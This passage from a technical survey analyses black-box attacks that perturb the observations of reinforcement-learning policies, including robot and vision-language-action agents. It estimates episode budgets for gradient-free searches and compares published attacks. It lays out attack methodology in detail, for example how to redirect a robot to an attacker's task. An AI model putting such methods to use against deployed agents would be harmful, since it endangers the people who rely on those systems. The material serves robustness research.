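The table works this out for two invented victims, both with σ = 200 and g = 2,000.

| | Robot with 11 sensor readings | One 84 by 84 frame |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, d | 11 | 7,056 |
| Probe size, c | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Pairs needed because of noise | 22 | about 353,000 |
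| Pairs needed because of random directions | 10 | 7,055 |
| Total pairs | 32 | about 360,000 |

The attacker needs 64 episodes for the robot, which is easy in a simulator, and 720,000 for the image. At 1,000 steps per episode and 15 decisions a second, 720,000 episodes take about a year and a half of continuous play.

The random-direction error is larger than the noise error only when σ is below about √2·cg. That threshold is 141 for the robot and 28 for the image. σ is above it in both cases, so noise causes more of the error. For the image, noise accounts for 98% of the total.

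Even after all these episodes, the error in the estimate is about as large as the true gradient, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.7. An attacker can manage with a less accurate estimate. If J is linear and equally steep in every pixel, the best perturbation with ε = 0.01 lowers the image policy's return by 1,680. After 1,000 pairs, stepping along the estimated signs would lower it by about 70, which is well below the chance variation in a single episode's return.

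Changing one input at a time is much worse here. Each pair of episodes has the same noise as before but measures only one slope, so the number of pairs needed grows with d² instead of d. The attack would need 242 pairs for the robot and about 2.5 billion for the image. Finite differences were more accurate when the policy gave precise scores, but with noisy returns, changing every input in every episode takes fewer episodes.

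The choice of baseline also affects the noise variance. A return-only attack fits the one-step task in the REINFORCE comparison by Qiu and colleagues, with the perturbation as the action and the whole episode as the step. If the attacker runs a fresh unperturbed episode for each direction and subtracts its return, the noise variance is four times as large as with two-sided pairs for the same number of episodes. Qiu and colleagues recommend subtracting the average return over many past episodes instead, which reduces the variance to nearly the two-sided level and lets the attacker try twice as many directions in the same number of episodes.

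The remaining setting is c. Doubling it cuts the noise term to a quarter, but the probe can't exceed ε without breaking the perturbation bound. A tight bound therefore makes the attack weaker and harder for the attacker to find.

### Credit, plateaus and yes-or-no outcomes

A fixed perturbation is a weak attack because the most harmful false reading usually changes during the episode. Choosing a separate perturbation for every step is harder. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) notes that gradient descent can solve this problem if the attacker knows the reward and the dynamics and both are differentiable. An attacker who sees only the return can't use this method, and can't optimize a surrogate objective instead, because the policy's output is hidden.

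With a separate perturbation for each of T steps, the attacker has d × T unknowns. That is 11,000 for the robot over 1,000 steps, and 3.8 million for an 84 by 84 frame over a 535-frame Breakout episode. The attacker needs T times as many pairs as for a fixed perturbation if the harmful directions at different steps are unrelated. If the same direction is harmful at every step, the attacker needs T² times as many, because a fixed perturbation has T small effects that add up, while a separate perturbation at one step has only its own effect. For the robot, 22 pairs become 22,000 at best and 22 million at worst.

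Assigning credit is another problem. If a sequence of perturbations changes the robot's action at 30 steps and only one of these changes makes it fall, the other 29 get equal credit. An attacker who sees the reward at every step can at least rule out the changes that came after the reward dropped.

A planned sequence can also go out of date during the episode. If the perturbation at step 10 makes the robot stumble, the robot reaches a different position by step 500, and the perturbation planned for that step may be harmless there.

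With discrete actions, the search can also get stuck on a plateau where no action flips. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of a flip, 37% of 1,000-step episodes contain none. Averaged over many starting positions, J is not completely flat, because some observations always lie close to a boundary between actions. But the slope may be very small, and the number of pairs scales with 1/g², so a gradient a tenth as long requires a hundred times as many episodes.

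When the attacker sees only success or failure, comparing perturbations takes many episodes. Suppose a perturbation lowers the victim's success rate from 95% to 90%. To detect this drop with 80% probability in a test at the 5% significance level, the attacker needs about 430 episodes with the perturbation and 430 without it. A random search that tried 100 candidates this way would take over 43,000 episodes. If all 100 were useless, two or three would still look like improvements.

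Large effects are much easier to detect. Telling 95% from 50% takes only about 15 episodes in each condition. An attacker with yes-or-no feedback therefore does best when a fragile victim's performance collapses suddenly, and worst when the attack must progress through many small improvements.

### Repeating the same episode

If the simulator lets the attacker fix the random seed, both episodes in a pair can start from the same position and have the same random events. If their returns then have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the number of pairs needed from 353,000 to about 35,000.

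The correlation may not stay that high. Once one action differs, the two episodes can drift apart until they are almost as different as episodes with separate seeds. For a deterministic policy with discrete actions, two episodes with a shared seed often have either the same return, because no action changed, or very different returns, with the difference depending mostly on how the episode happened to unfold afterwards. So the attacker still has to average over many seeds.

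Being able to save and reload the simulator helps more. The attacker can return to step 500 repeatedly, try a different perturbation each time, and see how the rest of the episode goes. This removes the noise from the first half of the episode and shows which steps matter. But it assumes that the attacker controls a simulator with the victim running inside it. Such an attacker can usually read the victim's actions too, and so can use the more efficient attacks from earlier sections. Resetting is also impossible on a real road, where the attacker can't repeat the traffic or the weather.

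### Searching over fewer numbers

The attacker can also reduce d by choosing a perturbation with only a few adjustable parts. In the image example, suppose the attacker divides the frame into 49 blocks of 12 by 12 pixels and shifts each block as a whole. If the slopes within a block are all equal, their effects add up, and overcoming the noise takes only 17 pairs, plus 48 for the random directions. If the slopes within a block are unrelated, most of their effects cancel. Overcoming the noise then takes 2,450 pairs, and the best block pattern does less than a tenth as much damage as the best pixel pattern.

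*AdvNav* (2026) takes this approach against agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building. The attack uses a few parameters to simulate fog or dust on the camera lens. After each trial, the attacker keeps the change if the attack improved and reverses the search direction if it didn't. This is close to the film-on-the-lens example, but the attacker sees more than the final result, because the score also includes the probabilities that the agent gave to every valid action along the way.

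An attacker can also measure which inputs matter before attacking. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes a method from 2020 that builds a static reward impact map. For each input feature, the attacker runs whole episodes, perturbing only that feature at every step, and records how far the expected reward falls. The map ranks the features by the size of this drop. The ranking uses the return, but the attacker computes each perturbation with the fast gradient sign method, so the method needs white-box access.

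A black-box attacker could replace the gradient with a simple test, shifting one sensor reading at a time up or down and measuring the episode return. Testing 11 readings in both directions, with 30 episodes per test, takes 660 episodes. If the return has a standard deviation of 200 points, this would reliably detect only drops of more than about 100 points. It would also miss shifts that are harmful only in combination.

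### Searching by rank

Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) is a search method that needs only a ranking of the candidates, not their exact scores. Martin and Collins (2026), in *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, describe how it works. With perturbations as the candidates and returns as the scores, the steps would be:

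1. The attacker draws a set of perturbations from a normal distribution. A covariance matrix controls its shape and a step size controls its width.
2. The attacker runs one or more episodes with each perturbation and sorts them by the victim's return.
3. The attacker moves the centre of the distribution towards the most harmful half, giving the best ones the most weight.
4. The attacker stretches the distribution along directions that have worked and widens it if recent moves agree with each other, or narrows it if they cancel out. The attacker then draws a new set.

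The usual number of candidates per round is 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, where n is the number of values to choose. This gives 11 candidates for the robot and 30 for the frame.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, show that the method needs little feedback. They attacked image classifiers that returned only a label, and asked people to pick the candidates that looked most like the original image, without scoring them. The search found misclassified images with at most 20 candidates per round and at most 200 rounds. In the experiments with people, it took about ten questions.

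Ranking is useful when returns are occasionally extreme. If one episode ends in a rare crash with a return of −5,000, its perturbation ranks first but counts no more than any other selected perturbation. In the two-point estimator, the same episode could outweigh hundreds of others.

Ranking doesn't remove the noise. If two perturbations have expected returns that differ by 100, and σ is 200, an attacker who runs one episode with each will rank them in the wrong order 36% of the time. Reducing this error rate to 5% takes 22 episodes per perturbation. Salamati and colleagues did not have this problem, because a classifier gives the same label every time for the same input.

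Martin and Collins faced a similar problem in tuning robotic exoskeletons, where measuring one setting takes minutes of walking. Their version of CMA-ES spends more time measuring candidates that are likely to be hard to tell apart. On four simulated problems, it converged 24% to 65% faster than using the best fixed measuring time. An attacker could allocate episodes the same way. Martin and Collins also note that Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all past measurements, is believed to do better than CMA-ES when there are about 20 parameters or fewer. In their tests, it was more efficient on the simpler problems but less efficient and less reliable on the complex ones.

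Neither method suits a full image. The covariance matrix for 7,056 pixels has about 25 million distinct entries, far more than the attacker could learn from any realistic number of episodes. Image attacks with CMA-ES can search a smaller space, such as the perturbation tiles used in *You Only Query Once* (2021). According to the same paper, a larger population handles a noisy objective better but requires more evaluations per round and slows convergence.

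Attacks on image classifiers give a rough idea of how many queries such an attack might need. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) compared CMA-ES with two simpler evolution strategies and found that CMA-ES needed the fewest queries on average in every test. In one of the harder tests, it succeeded on 77% of images with a mean of about 5,500 queries. If each query were a 1,000-step episode, that would be 5.5 million steps, not counting any episodes repeated to reduce noise.

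### Training an attacking policy

The remaining approach is to train an attacking policy. It can't go out of date as a planned sequence can, because it responds to the victim's current state. It also has fewer values to optimize. The attacking network that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021 has two layers of 64 units. With 11 sensor readings, that makes about 5,600 weights, compared with 11,000 values in a 1,000-step sequence.

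The attacker's task is again a Markov decision process, with the victim's reward negated. Russo and Proutiere give its transition rule. In the true state s, the attacker's action is the false observation s̄, which must lie within ε of the truth. The victim responds to s̄, so the next state follows

P̄(s′ | s, s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum covers every action the victim might take in response to the false observation. The attacker doesn't need to know π or P, because running the episode produces samples from P̄.

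This requires a victim that stays fixed and has no memory. If the victim remembers earlier observations, the true state no longer determines how it will respond, and the attacker needs memory too. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a recurrent network when the victim had one.

The attacker can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to assign credit to individual perturbations. It learns a value function, which predicts the reward remaining in the episode from the current state. If the victim earns less reward than predicted after a perturbation, the attacker makes that perturbation more likely in similar states. One episode can provide a thousand such comparisons instead of one.

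Russo and Proutiere also found a shortcut. For a deterministic victim, the value of a false observation depends only on the action that it causes:

Q_attacker(s, s̄) = −Q_attacked victim(s, π(s̄))

The attacker can therefore learn the value of each victim action instead of each possible false observation. In Pong, for example, the attacker has much less to learn because the game has a few actions but an enormous number of possible frames. This method requires the attacker to see which action the victim takes.

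To simplify the attack on Pong, they instead reduced the screen to four numbers, the ball's two coordinates and the vertical positions of the two paddles, and let the attacker change one of them by one pixel per frame. The attacker then has at most eight possible changes, and a DQN can learn to choose among them. After 500 training episodes, the victim's score had fallen from the maximum to close to the minimum.

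The attacker in this experiment saw the reward at every step. In Pong, this meant it saw each point as it was won or lost, and a full game has at least 21 points. The 500 episodes therefore gave it over 10,000 separate results, while an attacker that saw only the final score would have had 500. With only eight changes to choose from, 500 results might still be enough for a cruder attack, but Russo and Proutiere did not test this.

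Their attacks on simpler control tasks also used the reward at every step. With ε = 0.07, the attack lowered the victim's performance by 30% on MountainCar with discrete actions but by only 13% on the version with continuous actions. They had trained these attackers at ε = 0.05 and then rescaled the limit, so an attacker does not need new training episodes each time the bound changes. The attacks worked about as well on other policies for the same task as on the policy they were trained against.

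Zhang and colleagues likewise stored the negated reward after every step. In their experiments on four simulated robots, they trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings for each victim and reported the most damaging one. They do not give the number of training steps per attacker, but the victims trained for 2 million steps each, or 10 million on Ant. If each attacker also trained for 2 million steps, one entry in the results would represent 200 to 400 million steps.

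Picking the best of these attackers is itself a return-only search, since it compares only their average episode rewards. Testing each attacker for 50 episodes adds 5,000 to 10,000 episodes in total. The search works because the candidates are already trained, so the differences between them are large.

### Learning from success and failure

In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue that a real attacker would not know the victim's reward, because a policy uses it only in training. Their attacker sees the true state at every step, but its reward depends only on whether the victim completes the task, which for a robot means running far enough or reaching a target.

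They appear to have attacked the same published policies as Zhang and colleagues, since the scores without an attack match, and they used the same bounds. They also retrained Zhang and colleagues' attack with the success signal instead of the negated reward, so the two kinds of feedback can be compared. The figures are average episode rewards.

| Robot | No attack | Attack trained on the reward at every step | Same attack trained on success | With an exploration bonus |
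|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 80 | 80 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 1,253 | 895 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 351 | 212 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 0 | 0 |

On Hopper, the attacker trained only on success did far more damage than the one that knew the full reward. Training an attacker is unreliable, so this may reflect a luckier or better-tuned run rather than an advantage of the simpler signal. On Ant, the attacker that knew the full reward did more damage. This is because the success signal counts standing still and running backwards as equal failures, so an attacker trained on it has no reason to make the robot run backwards. The HalfCheetah zeros are harder to interpret. They did not vary over 300 episodes, which would be odd for a moving robot, so negative scores may have been cut off at zero.

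The difficulty with a success signal is getting started. If the victim succeeds in every episode, every perturbation seems equally useless, and the attacker has nothing to learn from. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a bonus for exploring. They tested four kinds:

- The state-coverage bonus rewards the attacker when the victim reaches states that are unusual among its most recent ones.
- The policy-coverage bonus does the same but compares them with every state reached since training began.
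- The risk bonus rewards keeping the victim close to a chosen bad state. They used its starting position.
- The divergence bonus rewards the attacker for behaving differently from its own earlier versions.

A bonus can lead the attacker to keep the victim wandering through new states without making it fail. An optional correction lowers the bonus's weight when the attack becomes less successful and raises it again when the attack improves.

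The best test of this idea is a set of nine tasks that reward the victim only for reaching its goal. The episode ends when the victim reaches it, so the reward contains little more than the episode's outcome. Each episode scores about 1 for success and about 0 for failure, and scores are averaged over 1,000 episodes.

| Task | No attack | No bonus | Policy-coverage bonus | Risk bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
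| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Walker2d | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Ant | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid, running | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Ant in four rooms | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Robot arm reaching | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.73 |
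| Average | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Random noise left the average at 0.96, so the damage came from learning. Even without a bonus, the attacker cut the average by more than half. This shows that an attacker can learn a strong attack with only outcomes as feedback, provided it can see the state at every step.

The bonuses helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On Walker2d, the risk bonus turned an attack that barely worked into one that always succeeded, using only 0.5 million of the 5 million available steps. On HalfCheetah, the same bonus made the attack useless. Walker2d falls over easily, unlike HalfCheetah, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the bonus suits robots with this weakness.

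Zheng and colleagues report that their method beat the attack without a bonus on all nine tasks, but they compare that one attack with the best of eight versions of their method (four bonuses, each with and without the correction). The policy-coverage bonus, which they recommend trying first, beat the attack without a bonus on only five of the nine tasks. On Ant, the best of the eight versions scored 0.10 and the attack without a bonus scored 0.12, a difference that could easily be chance. An attacker who doesn't know which version will work has to train several, and training all eight would take 40 million steps.

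If episodes last up to 1,000 steps, 0.5 million steps contain at least 500 episodes, roughly the number needed to estimate a single success rate well enough to notice a five-point drop. The Walker2d attacker could learn a whole attack in a similar number of episodes because it got feedback at every step instead of one measurement per episode. At each step it saw where the victim was and earned a bonus there, so it could make progress long before the victim first failed.

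### What feedback the 2026 attacks use

A limited literature search found no published attack that changes a policy's observations and learns from the episode return alone, whether by random differences, CMA-ES or any other method. The query estimates above for fixed perturbations are therefore predictions that nobody appears to have tested. The nine tasks with outcome-only rewards are the closest evidence. Several attacks from 2026 run whole episodes or are labelled black-box, but they all rely on another source of information or change something other than the observations.

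Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, look for one perturbation that makes a robot carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Their stated goal is to maximise the number of episodes in which this happens, which is exactly a return-only objective. The search works differently:

1. The attacker runs episodes with the current perturbation and records the states that the robot reaches.
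2. The attacker compares the position of the robot's hand with a successful run of the attacker's task, and finds the point where progress stalls.
3. At that point and at earlier ones, the attacker gives the policy a clean image and the attacker's instruction, and records the actions it returns.
4. The attacker uses the policy's exact gradients to find a perturbation that produces these actions under the user's instruction, and then repeats the process.

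The attack uses the success count only to choose which perturbation to keep and when to stop. It is white-box and runs episodes to collect states, not to estimate gradients. It needs these episodes because a perturbation that changes early actions also changes the later states, which is also why a planned sequence goes out of date.

The demonstration-guided attack by Fan and colleagues uses neither queries to the victim nor the victim's returns. The only rewards come from a policy that the attacker trains in the simulator for two rounds of 6,000 steps. The model that scores safety learns to distinguish the states this policy reaches from those in the recorded episodes, so anything unlike the recordings counts as potentially unsafe. The victim's reward and safety cost are used only in the final evaluation. In 7 of the 15 test conditions, this attack did more damage than reference attacks with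 access to the victim's reward and cost critics. When a good simulator is available, building models in it may therefore be more effective than using episodes to measure the victim's return.

*SABER* (2026) trains an attacker on rewards for whole episodes, treating the robot's policy as a black box. The rewards depend on whether the robot fails, takes unnecessarily long or breaks a safety rule. But the attacker changes only the robot's written instructions, not its camera images. Text edits have a much smaller search space than pixels, so the result is weak evidence of how many episodes an observation attack would need.

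| Attack | What the attacker learns from | Return or outcome alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Russo and Proutiere | State and reward at every step | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | State and reward at every step | Only when choosing among trained attackers |
| Zheng and colleagues, outcome-only tasks | State at every step, success or failure | Nearly, apart from the states |
| *AdvNav* | Action probabilities and final navigation scores | No |
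| Ye and colleagues | Exact gradients, states and target actions | Only when choosing which perturbation to keep |
| Fan and colleagues | Recorded episodes and the attacker's own simulator | No, the victim gives no feedback |
| *SABER* | Rewards for whole episodes | Mostly, but it changes instructions, not observations |
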